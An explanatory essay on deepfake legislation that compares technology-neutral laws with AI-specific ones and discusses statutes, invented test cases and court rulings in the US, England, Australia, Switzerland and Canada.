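# Should deepfake laws cover any realistic depiction made without consent, or only AI-generated ones?

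## What deepfake laws cover and how they define a fake

In ordinary use, a deepfake is a realistic fake picture, video or sound recording of a person, made with artificial intelligence (AI). Software learns a face or a voice from existing photographs and recordings, then produces new material in which the person seems to do or say something they never did. Since 2019, almost every US state has passed at least one law against some use of deepfakes. The US federal government, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia have their own rules.

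Deepfake laws differ in which fakes they cover. Some apply only if an AI system made or altered the depiction. Others depend on what the depiction shows, so they treat a montage pasted together by hand the same way as the output of an image generator. People faked photographs long before AI and can still do it without AI, so the definition can decide whether the law applies in real cases. It also determines how much satire, film-making and ordinary photo editing the law covers.

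### The word and its meanings

"Deepfake" combines "fake" with "deep learning", the branch of AI that trains neural networks with many layers. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) traces the word to November 2017, when a user of the discussion site Reddit posted fabricated sexual material made by swapping faces. Members of a Reddit forum worked together on software that put women's faces into pornography without their consent, and Reddit banned the forum in February 2018. People kept using the word after the ban, and by the time Williams (2024) surveyed state laws in *US States Struggle to Define “Deepfakes” and Related Terms*, they were applying it to still images and cloned voices as well as video.

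The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a US group that works against image-based sexual abuse, advises legislators to avoid the term "deepfake" because abusers coined it. The group prefers "sexually explicit digital forgeries", and Congress used a similar term, "digital forgery", in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025.

Researchers use the word loosely too. Liu and his co-authors took the 1,000 papers that Google Scholar ranked highest for "deepfake" together with "artificial intelligence" and kept 826 peer-reviewed ones. They used a language model to extract each paper's definition, then checked by hand the 120 papers where the model's reasoning conflicted with its answer. They found no clear definition in 167 papers. Most of the other 659 defined a deepfake as something like the Reddit case: 95% included replacing one person's identity with another's, and 95% included an intent to deceive. Far fewer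 covered other cases. About 9% counted changes to someone who remains the same person, such as ageing a face, about 6% counted people who do not exist, and 17% allowed for uses that deceive nobody.

This is partly because different fields use the word for different purposes. Researchers who build detectors care about attempts to fool people, while medical researchers have applied the term to artificial X-rays of arthritic knees, made to enlarge a set of training images. Liu and colleagues searched only for papers that also mentioned artificial intelligence, so their results cannot settle a question that matters for legislation, whether a fake has to involve AI to count as a deepfake.

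Many fakes combine AI with manual editing. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, describe workflows in which a generative model makes one part of a picture, conventional retouching blends it in, and compression for a particular platform hides the joins. They place edits on a scale. Cropping and colour correction change how a picture looks without changing what it depicts. Erasing a banner or thinning a crowd in a news photograph changes the impression of an event. Face swaps and cloned voices attribute invented words or deeds to someone. Their working definition of a deepfake covers any media plausible enough to create a false impression about "who did what, when, or where", provided that AI materially helped to make it. They do not specify how much help is material, which is a bigger problem for a prosecutor than for a researcher.

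### Four kinds of law

California, Texas and Virginia passed the first state deepfake laws in 2019, according to *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025), which analysed 319 state bills. By July 2026, 49 states had passed at least one, and 87% of the laws dated from 2024 or later, according to *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (Ryan, 2026), a summary of the count kept by the political reference site Ballotpedia. Most of the legislative activity falls into four categories, and each needs a definition of the material it covers.

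Intimate image laws ban sharing, and in some places making, nude or sexual depictions of a real person without consent. Ryan counts 48 states with a law on sexual deepfakes, including laws on child sexual abuse material; 36 states have laws covering both children and adults. Many of these laws amend older statutes on "revenge porn", the sharing of real intimate pictures. Virginia amended its statute in 2019, according to MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act makes publication a crime and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a request. State totals vary considerably depending on which laws are counted. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026) gives totals of 31 states for deepfakes of minors and 22 for deepfakes containing sexual images.

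Likeness laws forbid using a person's recognisable appearance or voice without permission, mostly for commercial purposes. They grew out of the right of publicity, an older right in many states to control how others exploit one's identity. At least five states have recently added rules for digital replicas, the usual US term for realistic computer-made versions of a person. WashU Law's *Intellectual Property* lists California, Illinois, Montana and New York. Inside Global Tech's *Tennessee Enacts Legislation to Protect Musicians from AI Generated Voice Impersonations* (2024) reports that Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 created a property right in one's own voice. Neither source gives a full count of states with such rules.

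Election deepfake laws either forbid deceptive fakes of candidates or require a disclaimer on them, often only in the last 90 days before a vote. Ryan counts 33 states that have enacted such a law and notes that those in Massachusetts and Hawaii are no longer in effect. That leaves 31, the same total the National Conference of State Legislatures reached in June 2026. In the conference's count, 28 states required disclosure, and Maryland, Minnesota and Texas banned certain fakes even with a warning attached, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Fewer than 31 are safely enforceable. A federal judge struck down California's ban in 2025, and the state has appealed. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that in September 2026 another judge found Montana's disclaimer law probably unconstitutional.

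Labelling laws require the companies behind large AI systems to mark what those systems produce, usually with hidden data that records which system made the file and when. California's law began to apply in August 2026. Connecticut, Utah and Washington passed theirs earlier that year, according to Pluribus News' *New laws require labels on AI-generated content* (2026). New York has a narrower rule, which since June 2026 has required advertisers to disclose any "synthetic performer", a computer-made figure that replaces a human actor.

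### Four ways of defining the material

A statute can cover fakes however they are made, with or without software. Texas's 2023 law on sexual deepfakes, as Williams quotes it, covered any video that "appears to depict a real person" doing something they never did, if its maker meant to fool people. In 2025, Arizona similarly extended its intimate image law to "realistic pictorial representations", as the law firm Orrick puts it in its *U.S. AI Law Tracker*.

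Another approach is to cover fakes made by any digital means, whether with an image generator or an ordinary photo editor. New York's advertising law applies to "digitally-created media that appear as a real person", according to *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026). Pennsylvania's forgery law covers a "digitally produced likeness", in Bloomberg Law's description.

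Other laws use an open list that names AI but also covers almost any other technology. The TAKE IT DOWN Act defines a digital forgery as an intimate depiction created through "software, machine learning, artificial intelligence, or any other computer-generated or technological means". New York's election law uses nearly the same wording. Oregon's refers to "artificial intelligence techniques or similar digital technology".

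Some laws cover only content that AI generated or altered. Washington's 2026 labelling act, the State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170*, concerns content that its title describes as "developed or modified by artificial intelligence". California requires political committees to label certain advertisements "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. The EU's AI Act limits its definition of a deepfake to material that AI generated or manipulated.

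Many deepfake laws are broader than their reputation because they use an open list, in which AI is only an example. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* defines a deepfake as requiring AI, and lawyers and journalists commonly describe the statutes the same way. But the TAKE IT DOWN Act's definition would cover every depiction it covers now even without the words "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence", since both are software, which the definition also lists. An open-list law is therefore at least as broad as one that covers any digital means.

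Laws with other wording also have labels that don't match their text. Orrick lists Arizona's amendment under "AI Intimate Images", although its operative phrase names no technology. The law firm's summary of Alabama's law uses the phrase "materially deceptive AI-generated media", but the disclaimer that protects a distributor must state that someone manipulated the media "by technical means". The state counts given earlier group laws by subject, not wording, so they don't show what share of deepfake laws is limited to AI, but not all 49 states have AI-specific laws.

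Open-ended wording lets a definition cover newer techniques. Washington's 2023 election law names "generative adversarial network techniques or other digital technology". A generative adversarial network trains two models against each other, one to produce images and the other to detect fakes. It was the leading way to synthesise faces when deepfakes first appeared. Newer image generators mostly use diffusion, which builds a picture by removing noise step by step. Washington's definition covers them only because it includes "or other digital technology".

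An AI-specific law depends much more on how it defines "artificial intelligence." Williams found in 2024 that very few of the intimate image laws that mention AI define it. Gardner and Cleland (2026), who oppose technology-based election rules, argue in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that a liar can evade a narrow definition by switching tools, while a broad one covers ordinary photo editing and even autocomplete. Their worry about breadth applies even more strongly to open lists. Most such laws don't cover every retouched portrait because the rest of the definition limits them, particularly a realism test, which sets how convincing a depiction must be. In California and Minnesota, for instance, the test is whether a reasonable person might mistake the fake for the real thing.

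### What "technology-neutral" means

Lawyers call a rule technology-neutral when it does not depend on a particular technology, and legislators tend to use the phrase as praise. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treated it as one of the "policy one-liners" of internet regulation and examined what its components might mean. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, complained that its supporters use it in "a number of divergent senses" and doubted that it always delivers what legislators want.

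Neutrality has a different meaning in telecoms law, where it stops the state from imposing a particular type of technology, so that the market decides which technologies succeed (Kamecke and Koerber, 2008). That meaning has little to do with deepfakes, because legislatures are not trying to preserve fair competition between methods of faking images.

A more useful sense of "technology-neutral" comes from product and safety regulation, where a rule can either require a particular component or require a result and leave the means open. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) explains that rules about results are harder to understand and apply, especially for small companies, so some regulators add examples of technologies that would satisfy the rule. An open-list definition has the same structure. It covers a result, a convincing false depiction,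 and mentions "artificial intelligence" to reassure police, judges and victims that the newest method counts. A deepfake law is therefore technology-neutral if it applies regardless of the tool or technique used to make the depiction. An any-digital-means law is only partly neutral by that standard, because it treats all software alike but excludes depictions made without a computer.

Whether a law covers real images is a separate question from which tools it covers, though the two are easily confused. Suppose one man leaks a genuine intimate photograph of his former partner and another fabricates one. A law can treat the two images alike or cover only the fabricated one, whatever software the second man used. The 2023 Texas definition did not restrict the tool, but it covered only depictions of events that never happened. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers both authentic and fabricated images but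 defines them separately. Australia's federal offence applies to both altered and unaltered material, while English law has a separate term, "purported intimate image", for fakes.

A law can be neutral about which tool made an image and about whether the image is authentic, but the two kinds of neutrality need separate arguments. Someone may think that a Photoshop fake and an AI fake wrong the victim equally, but that leaking a real photograph is a different wrong because it exposes something true that the victim had kept private. That person should want a law that treats fakes alike whatever tool made them, but distinguishes them from real photographs.

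### Five test cases

The following cases are invented. In each of them the person depicted has not agreed to anything.

1. An AI face swap. A man collects photographs of a former colleague from her social media pages and loads them into face-swapping software, which puts her face on a performer in an existing sex video. People who know her take the result for real.

2. A hand-made Photoshop composite. The same man uses the same photographs and no AI. He cuts out the colleague's face, lays it over the face in a nude photograph of another woman, and matches the skin tone and the light by hand. It takes him an evening, and the picture is as convincing as the video.

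3. A lookalike actor filmed on a phone. A campaign worker hires an actor who resembles a candidate for mayor and can imitate his voice. She films the actor accepting an envelope of cash and posts the clip as footage of the candidate. Nobody edits the recording in any way.

4. Real footage slowed down. An opponent takes one minute of a genuine speech by that candidate and slows it to three-quarters of its speed, using a basic video editor with no AI in it. The candidate now sounds drunk. He did speak every word, in that order. Misleading recordings of this sort, made without AI, often go by the name "cheapfakes".

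5. A realistic drawing. An artist works from a published photograph of an actress and draws her nude, in pencil on paper, then posts a scan. Her face is unmistakable. On a phone screen some viewers mistake the drawing for a black-and-white photograph, though anyone who enlarges it can see the pencil strokes.

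## The case for covering any realistic depiction, however it was made

Supporters of technology-neutral laws would treat the AI face swap and the hand-made Photoshop composite as the same offence. In both cases the man used photographs of the same colleague to make something that looked real, without her permission. RAINN, a US organisation that works against sexual violence, states this view plainly in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse Laws*, its guidance for state legislators. It wants definitions to "focus on the manipulation, not on the technology used". RAINN argues that people have manipulated pictures for as long as pictures have existed, and that the methods have improved but the intent has stayed the same.

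### Four arguments

Set out as premises and conclusions, the main arguments run as follows.

1. Sharing an intimate picture of a woman wrongs her because she has not consented. She has not consented to a fake either, whatever tool its maker used. The law should therefore depend on her consent and ignore the tool.
2. Conduct that does the same injury deserves the same rule. A convincing nude picture injures the woman it shows whether an image generator or a patient hand produced it. The same rule should therefore apply to both.
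3. Legislators cannot foresee the next technique for making fakes. A statute that covers only named techniques will miss whatever replaces them. It should therefore describe the result.
4. A good fake looks like a real photograph. If the law has one offence for real images and another for fakes, prosecutors and victims may have to establish which kind they face before they can use either. One offence should therefore cover both.

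The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, relies on the argument from consent in its report *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022). It calls the lack of consent "the key feature" of the abuse. Under its proposed basic offence, prosecutors would not have to prove harm. They would not have to prove a motive either, since people share intimate images as a joke, for money, for status or for no clear reason.

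Consent matters much less outside intimate images. Newspapers print photographs of politicians without asking them, and cartoonists draw them in ways they would never agree to. Lack of consent alone can't make a political depiction unlawful, so a law on election fakes needs another element, usually deception. The argument for covering depictions however they were made still applies, because a campaign worker who films a lookalike taking a bribe can deceive voters as thoroughly as one who generates the scene with AI.

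The argument from injury depends on a factual claim about what victims suffer, and the evidence on that has to be assessed separately. The argument from obsolescence is sound, but it proves less than its supporters sometimes think. It shows that a law shouldn't define deepfakes only by today's techniques, but it doesn't count against an open list such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act's, which includes AI only as an example.

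The case for a single offence concerns whether an image is real or fabricated, so someone could accept the other three arguments and still want a separate law for real photographs. RAINN and the Law Commission add a practical reason to cover both kinds of image together, at least where the fakes are intimate and good enough to pass for real.

### What supporters propose

RAINN's model statute defines a depiction as "any voice or visual material created or altered by any means". It then gives examples, including software, machine learning and artificial intelligence, in nearly the same words as the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The federal definition requires some technological means, but RAINN's list only illustrates "any means", so its definition also covers an image made with scissors and glue.

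The model text would make it an offence to possess, disclose or threaten to disclose a depiction of an identifiable person's intimate conduct. The offender must intend harm, know that it will follow, or recklessly disregard the possibility. Labelling the depiction as fake would not be a defence.

RAINN also advises states to cover real and manipulated material in a single statute, because it considers the harm equivalent and warns that separating the two creates "difficult evidentiary barriers". For example, it says many older statutes on intimate images do not cover a picture that joins a woman's real face to a computer-generated body, because the intimate part of the picture is not hers. RAINN's definitions would cover that picture. They would also cover a stranger's face on the victim's real body if a birthmark or some other feature identifies her.

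This text's weakness is that it has no realism test. As worded, it would cover the pencil drawing of the actress, and even a crude cartoon of a neighbour, if the person who kept it knew that keeping it would hurt her. RAINN describes the problem as images "virtually indistinguishable from reality", so a legislature could add a realism test and still achieve most of what RAINN wants.

The Law Commission's proposal is narrower. Its Recommendation 21, reproduced in the blog post *Sexting* (2022), would extend the offences of sharing or threatening to share an intimate image. They would cover images that someone has altered, or has created "whether by digital or non-digital means", if the result "appears to be an intimate image of a person". "Non-digital means" includes a darkroom composite or a photographed collage. Since the Commission defines an image as a photograph or video, a drawing that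 looks like a drawing probably wouldn't be covered.

The Commission consulted for three months and received 354 written responses. It was well aware of AI, citing a website that digitally undressed women in photographs and received 38 million hits in the first eight months of 2021. It still recommended that the law treat deepfakes and the output of such sites the same way as older kinds of alteration.

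The Law Commission stopped short of recommending an offence of making fake intimate images without consent, although consultees had told it that making them may be common and can cause harm similar to that of other forms of intimate image abuse. The Commission concluded that most of the harm arises when someone shares the image or threatens to. *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse* (Allen, 2022) objects that the full report calls making such an image a "violation of the subject's sexual autonomy" but leaves it lawful.

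Allen has found a real tension between the argument from consent and the argument from injury. If the wrong is the missing consent, the man has wronged his colleague as soon as he finishes the picture, even if he never shows it to anyone. But if the wrong is the injury, it is much less clear that he has done anything to her until somebody sees the picture or she learns that it exists. Both positions allow the law to ignore how the picture was made, but they lead to different offences, and Parliament later sided with Allen.

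For likenesses in general, the main official proposal is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It recommends a federal right against replicas, "whether generated by AI or otherwise", that are realistic enough to be hard to tell from authentic depictions. The Office had asked for public comments, and most of the roughly 1,000 that addressed digital replicas favoured a new federal law on them.

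The Office defines a digital replica as a recording or image that someone "digitally created or manipulated". This covers work made with any computer program, including the Photoshop composite, but not a composite made with scissors. The limit has some practical appeal. The Motion Picture Association told the Office that film-makers have long used make-up and prosthetics to make actors resemble the people they play, and a digital definition leaves those techniques alone. The limit is harder to defend on the argument from injury, which gives no reason to exclude depictions made without a computer.

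In other respects the proposed right is fairly narrow. The Office wanted to leave out catchphrases and caricatures, which state publicity rights sometimes cover. People would be liable for distributing a replica, not for creating one, and only if they actually knew that it was a replica of a particular person and was unauthorised. But the right would belong to everyone, famous or not, and would extend beyond commercial uses.

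The Office's reasons are almost entirely about AI. It writes that the "speed, precision, and scale" of AI-made replicas call for prompt federal action. But it does not make AI part of its definition of what the law should forbid. A new technology can be the reason for passing a law now even if the law also covers depictions made in other ways.

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative uses the term "sexually explicit digital forgeries" instead of "deepfakes", which also fits this approach. The term identifies the material by its content and falsity and, like the Copyright Office's definition, covers only digital material.

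### How the English offences work

English law now does most of what the Law Commission proposed, and it goes further on creating images. Until 2024 the main offence was section 33 of the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, which covered disclosing private sexual photographs and films with intent to cause distress. It excluded images that became private and sexual only because someone had altered them, so it did not cover a man who posted a sexual deepfake of his former partner, even if he openly wanted to distress her. The government accepted the Commission's recommendations in November 2022, according to the Commission's *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*, and Parliament added new sharing offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. These offences came into force on 31 January 2024.

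Section 66B contains the sharing offences. Suppose the man in the Photoshop case posts his composite. A prosecutor using the basic offence has to prove that:

- he intentionally shared a photograph or film;
- it "shows, or appears to show", his colleague in an intimate state;
- she did not consent to the sharing; and
- he did not reasonably believe that she did.

He has a defence if he can prove a reasonable excuse, such as passing the image to the police to help detect a crime. His motive matters only for the more serious versions of the offence, which require that he intended to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for sexual gratification. These carry up to two years in prison, compared with up to six months for the basic offence. Threatening to share such an image is a separate offence, even if the image does not exist.

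The offence's breadth comes largely from the words "appears to show" and from a broad definition of "photograph" and "film". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Online Safety Act* (2024), a circular for police and other authorities, explains that both terms include images made or altered "by computer graphics (or in any other way)", so long as the result appears to be a photograph or film. The circular adds that the offence covers a genuine photograph of somebody else who looks like the victim, such as her identical twin. The offence also covers sharing on paper, so the man would commit it if he printed his composite and passed it round the office.

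The prosecutor has to prove the same things for the AI face swap. She doesn't have to prove which program the man used, or whether he used one. She doesn't have to prove that the image is fake either, because section 66B covers both a real photograph, which "shows" the victim, and a fabricated one, which "appears to show" her. The section therefore applies however the image was made and whether or not it is real, which is what RAINN means by a single statute.

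Section 66E, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added with effect from 6 February 2026, covers creation. A person commits an offence by intentionally creating a "purported intimate image" of another adult without her consent and without reasonably believing that she consents. The image must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of her, but must not be only a photograph or film of her. It must also appear to be of an adult and to show her in an intimate state. The text does not mention AI or software. An exception protects some ordinary edits that expose nothing new. A reasonable excuse is again a defence, and the government must review that defence within two years.

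The man therefore commits an offence even if he makes the composite at home and never shows it to anyone. Section 66F also makes it an offence to ask someone else to make one, wherever that person is and whether or not the image is ever made. That section covers requests to people, so a man who prompts a nudification tool, software that turns an ordinary picture into a fake nude, is probably creating an image rather than requesting one. Either offence is punishable by a fine or by up to the maximum prison term for a summary offence, currently six months. Prosecutors have up to three years to bring the case, which helps when a victim discovers the image late.

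English law distinguishes fake images from real ones in its creation offence, though not in its sharing offence. Section 66E, the creation offence, applies only if the image "is not, or is not only, a photograph or film of the person". If the accused says the picture is a genuine photograph, the prosecutor has to show that it is not to convict him of creating it. Parliament could hardly have avoided this, because making a fake and secretly photographing someone undressed are different acts, and England already had a voyeurism offence for the second. A single rule therefore has the most practical benefit for sharing, where the accused does the same thing with either kind of image.

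### A penalty in Australia

Australia already had a broad civil law when it adopted its federal criminal offence in 2024. The Online Safety Act 2021 forbids posting an intimate image of someone without consent, and its definition covers an image that "depicts, or appears to depict" a person undressed or in a sexual act, where people reasonably expect privacy. Parliament passed the Act before nudification tools were as common as they are now, so the first penalty case under it is a useful test of whether general wording still applies as technology changes.

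The Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)* (2025) concerned 12 deepfake images of six people, which Anthony Rotondo posted between November 2022 and May 2023 on a website that collects such material. He found a picture of each person online, uploaded it to a webpage that produced naked or semi-naked versions, and saved the result. When the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, ordered him to take images down, he replied, "The removal notice means nothing to me." He kept posting, including some images in retaliation against people involved in issuing the notice.

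In September 2025 the court ordered him to pay A$343,500. The penalty was between A$15,000 and A$18,500 for each image he posted before the regulator sent him a removal notice, and A$35,000 for each one he posted afterwards. The remaining A$40,000 was for ignoring the notice and a related direction. Whether he had broken the law did not depend on the software he used, which the agreed facts describe only as a webpage that let him create the images.

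The case is a limited precedent on the definition because Rotondo represented himself and admitted liability, so nobody argued that a generated image falls outside the Act. The judge did check the point independently and was satisfied that the images met the statutory definition. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, gave evidence that the harm comes from people sharing and viewing these images, and not solely from misleading anyone about whether they are real. If she is right, that supports applying the law regardless of the tool used, but it also makes it harder to explain why the law should cover only realistic depictions.

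### Whether any new law is necessary

Some people go further and argue that if the tool does not matter, the law already forbids the conduct that deserves punishment, so a deepfake statute would only duplicate it.

Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, took this position. In May 2023 Raphaël Mahaim, a Green member of parliament, proposed legislation on deepfakes in the public sphere, including a duty to label them. The Council asked parliament to reject the motion, partly because it saw no gaps in criminal or civil law, according to datenrecht.ch's *NR vorläufig kein Deep Fake Gesetz notwendig* (2025). It also preferred to wait for its broader work on AI regulation. The lower house rejected the motion by 111 votes to 70 in May 2025.

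David Vasella, the lawyer who founded datenrecht.ch, takes a similar view in Swissinfo's *How Switzerland is tackling the AI deepfake menace*. He argues that laws written specifically for deepfakes would overlap with existing ones and could make the law less clear. He would rather see existing laws enforced, and thinks doubling the data protection authority's resources could achieve far more than a new statute.

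The Swiss government has since changed its mind about the duties of companies. In June 2026 it and the lower house accepted a second motion from Mahaim, this time on sexualised deepfakes, after a scandal over fake nudes that people had generated with Grok, the AI system built into the social media platform X. The motion would require AI platforms to assess the risks of such content and take protective measures, under a supervisory body that could impose sanctions. It does not commit the government to a new offence for the people who make and share the images, so the government may still believe that the criminal code covers them.

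This view is strongest where an offence depends on what someone does to the victim. The Copyright Office describes a finance worker who paid out $25.6 million after a video call in which every other participant was fake, and a lawyer who heard his son's cloned voice asking him to wire $9,000 for bail. Obtaining money by deceit is fraud whether the swindler clones a voice, hires a mimic or writes a convincing letter. Blackmail and harassment don't depend on the method either, so legislators can punish these offences without defining a deepfake.

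Other general offences are narrower than they look. Since January 2024 it has been a crime in England to send a message that the sender knows to be false, intending to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to its likely audience. The offence applies whatever technology was used. But the campaign worker with the lookalike actor wants the candidate to lose votes and doesn't intend to harm the people who watch the clip. A man who shares a fake nude with friends for amusement may not intend that kind of harm to anyone either. The Law Commission found that prosecutors sometimes used harassment, blackmail and communications offences against intimate image abuse when the facts fit, but it still counted the sharing of sexual deepfakes as a gap in the law.

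American civil law is just as patchy. The Copyright Office reviewed state privacy and publicity rights and federal laws on copyright, trade marks, consumer protection and communications, and concluded that they do not give victims enough redress. Indiana and Ohio, for example, protect a person's likeness only if it has commercial value, which excludes nearly every victim of an intimate fake.

A criminal case on Long Island shows how such a gap can affect victims. Patrick Carey took ordinary photos from the Instagram and Facebook pages of more than a dozen women he had known in high school and turned them into sexual images. He posted them on a pornography site with the women's full names, phone numbers and addresses, and encouraged other users to harass and threaten them, NBC New York reported from court documents. He was still posting within hours of his arrest in 2021.

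In April 2023 a court sentenced him to six months in jail and ten years' probation. Anne Donnelly, the district attorney of Nassau County, said that creating a fake sexual image was not a crime in New York. The LI Herald's *Donnelly proposes new legislation following Seaford man's sentencing for 'deepfake' porn* reports that she attributed the sentence to one of the images he had posted, which was sexually explicit and showed an underage girl. By her account, he would have avoided jail if every image had shown an adult. She told Long Island Business that the state lacked adequate laws to protect adults and children from deepfake pornography, and she proposed a bill to add them.

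Donnelly was the prosecutor and was campaigning for her own bill, so she had a reason to stress the gap. Even so, the case is strong evidence against the claim that general law is enough, and it gives some support to technology-neutral drafting. Donnelly (2024) wrote a year after the sentencing that Carey had used "widely available mobile editing software", which could describe an AI face-swapping app or a simple tool for cutting and pasting. Which kind of tool it was made no difference to the women, but it could have decided the case under an AI-specific law.

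Canada is a closer test because its statute already looked technology-neutral. Section 162.1 of the Criminal Code, in force since 2015, makes it a crime to distribute an intimate image without consent. It defines such an image as "a visual recording of a person made by any means". The person must be nude or engaged in explicit sexual activity, and must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy "at the time of the recording".

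In October 2025 an Ontario judge, Brian Puddington, held that these words did not cover a fake nude of a man's wife that he was accused of sharing on social media. CP24's *Man accused of sharing fake nude image of wife did not commit a crime* (2025) reported that Puddington still called the conduct "morally reprehensible and, frankly, obscene". The phrase "made by any means" had removed any restriction on the tool, but the word "recording" still required something to record.

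The same question arose in the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia's *R v MSK* (2026), where both sides argued it at length. The accused had taken social media photographs of women he had known at school, run them through nudification tools called Undress and Clothoff.io, and sent the results to the women or to people they knew. He pleaded guilty to criminal harassment and to sending an obscene picture, so general offences did apply to him. The parties disputed whether he had also distributed intimate images.

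The prosecution relied on a 2021 appeal ruling that treated a live FaceTime call as a visual recording, even though the call did not have to be saved. It argued that if the court could read "recording" that broadly to keep up with technology, the term could also cover convincing fakes of identifiable people. The defence replied that FaceTime transmits camera footage, whereas generative AI produces a scene that was never filmed. It added that Parliament did not have such images in mind in 2015, and that it was up to Parliament to extend the definition to include them.

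Two law professors whose work the court discussed also disagree about the definition. Suzie Dunn reads it as covering only authentic images. Robert Diab agrees that this is its plain meaning but thinks courts should depart from it, because otherwise a man could escape the law by doctoring a real nude photograph of his partner before posting it. That result would be absurd, but Dunn's reading fits the text better, since a generated nude has no "time of the recording" at which the woman was undressed and expected privacy. Canadian courts must also resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the accused, so victims cannot count on a broad reading.

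The same Criminal Code avoids this problem in its definition of child pornography, which covers a "visual representation", whether or not it was made by electronic or mechanical means. Dunn and Diab agree that this includes deepfakes, and courts in Quebec and British Columbia have each sentenced an offender on that basis, though both offenders had pleaded guilty. Neither this definition nor the one for intimate images mentions AI, but this one covers AI fakes because a representation, unlike a recording, can show something that never happened.

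Existing law can therefore cover deepfakes, but only if it defines an image by what it appears to show rather than by how it was made. The Australian definition included the words "appears to depict" and worked without amendment, while England had to replace an offence that excluded altered images. The Canadian government also chose to amend its law, proposing a bill in December 2025 that would expressly add deepfakes to section 162.1, according to the lawyer's blog post *Canada's new proposed law to outlaw explicit deepfakes* (2026).

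## The case for naming AI in the law

People who want deepfake laws to name AI argue that AI created the problem legislators are trying to solve, and that a law with criminal penalties should go no further than that problem. They rarely claim that hand-made fakes are harmless. Skilled people could always paste a colleague's face onto a nude body, but few legislatures thought this deserved its own offence. England's 2015 offence even excluded such pictures. Legislators took more interest once people could make a convincing fake without skill.

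### What AI changed

That change came quickly, as Rosen describes in *Deepfakes and Intimate Partner Violence*. By January 2018, only months after the first deepfakes appeared on Reddit, another Reddit user had built an application that automated the process. Anyone with a few photographs of a woman can now make a sexual fake of her, without technical skill or a nude picture to start from. Former partners usually have plenty of photographs, but acquaintances can make fakes too. One user of the chat service Discord described making a video of a girl from the same high school using hundreds of pictures from her Instagram and Facebook accounts.

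A difference in cost can be a good reason to treat two technologies differently. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) gives the example of junk faxes, which a legislature might restrict more tightly than junk email because the costs differ. By the same reasoning, a legislature could forbid a cheap way of faking pictures without restricting a slow and difficult one.

The comparison with faxes is limited. A junk fax uses up the recipient's own paper, so it costs her more than an email would, but it is much less clear that an AI fake hurts a woman more than an equally convincing composite. Cheap tools mainly increase how many people make fakes and how many women they target. That is a strong reason to legislate now, and perhaps to regulate the tools, but it does little to justify exempting someone who used Photoshop.

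### Fair warning

People should be able to tell from the text of a criminal law whether what they are about to do is a crime. Lawyers call this fair warning, and it is one reason courts read unclear offences in favour of the accused.

The US Supreme Court applied the principle to a fairly new technology in McBoyle v. United States (1931). A federal statute punished anyone who took a stolen motor vehicle across state lines, and it covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". McBoyle had moved a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. An aeroplane fits those words, but Justice Holmes wrote that they made people think of vehicles on land, and that a law should give its warning "in language that the common world will understand". The Court overturned the conviction, and Congress later added aircraft to the statute by name.

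The case is good support for naming AI somewhere in a deepfake law. The prosecution would have succeeded if the statute had included the word "aircraft" rather than relying on the catch-all phrase at the end of its list. The case also suggests that legislators shouldn't rely too heavily on phrases such as "other technological means" to cover techniques not yet invented.

Supporters of AI-specific laws can add that people know whether they used a face-swapping app but have to guess whether a jury will find the result convincing, because realism is a matter of opinion. Most AI-specific laws also have a realism test, however, so people who use AI have to make the same guess. Naming AI therefore gives clear notice only to people who avoid it altogether, and even they may be mistaken, because photo software increasingly applies AI automatically. The notice is even less clear because, as Williams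 found, very few intimate image laws define AI.

A law can give fair warning without being limited to AI. An open list that includes AI as an example warns the user of a face-swapping app just as well as a law limited to AI would. Under the English offence, a man who uses Photoshop to make a naked picture of a colleague has little reason to complain of unfair warning, since he should know that the picture "appears to show" the colleague naked.

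### Lawful art and a clear signal

An AI-only law doesn't cover depictions made without AI, so film-makers can use prosthetics, impersonators can perform and artists can make collages without checking whether an exemption applies. Legislators don't have to foresee each of these activities and write an exemption for it, which they might do badly.

Legislatures around the world have been moving towards narrower laws on false content. In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) examined 409 laws, proposals and policies on misinformation and related harms. Early measures often banned "false information" in general, while more recent ones increasingly deal with particular problems, such as deepfakes, election interference and intimate images. Governments or courts had repealed, withdrawn or struck down 34 of the older measures.

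But most of the examples that Abbas and colleagues give are laws limited by the harm they cover, not by the tool used. The English offence of sharing intimate images doesn't mention software, yet it protects cartoonists well enough because it covers only images that appear to be photographs or films. An AI-only law doesn't protect a satirist who uses an image generator, so limiting a law to AI will protect less of satirists' and film-makers' work as more of them adopt such tools.

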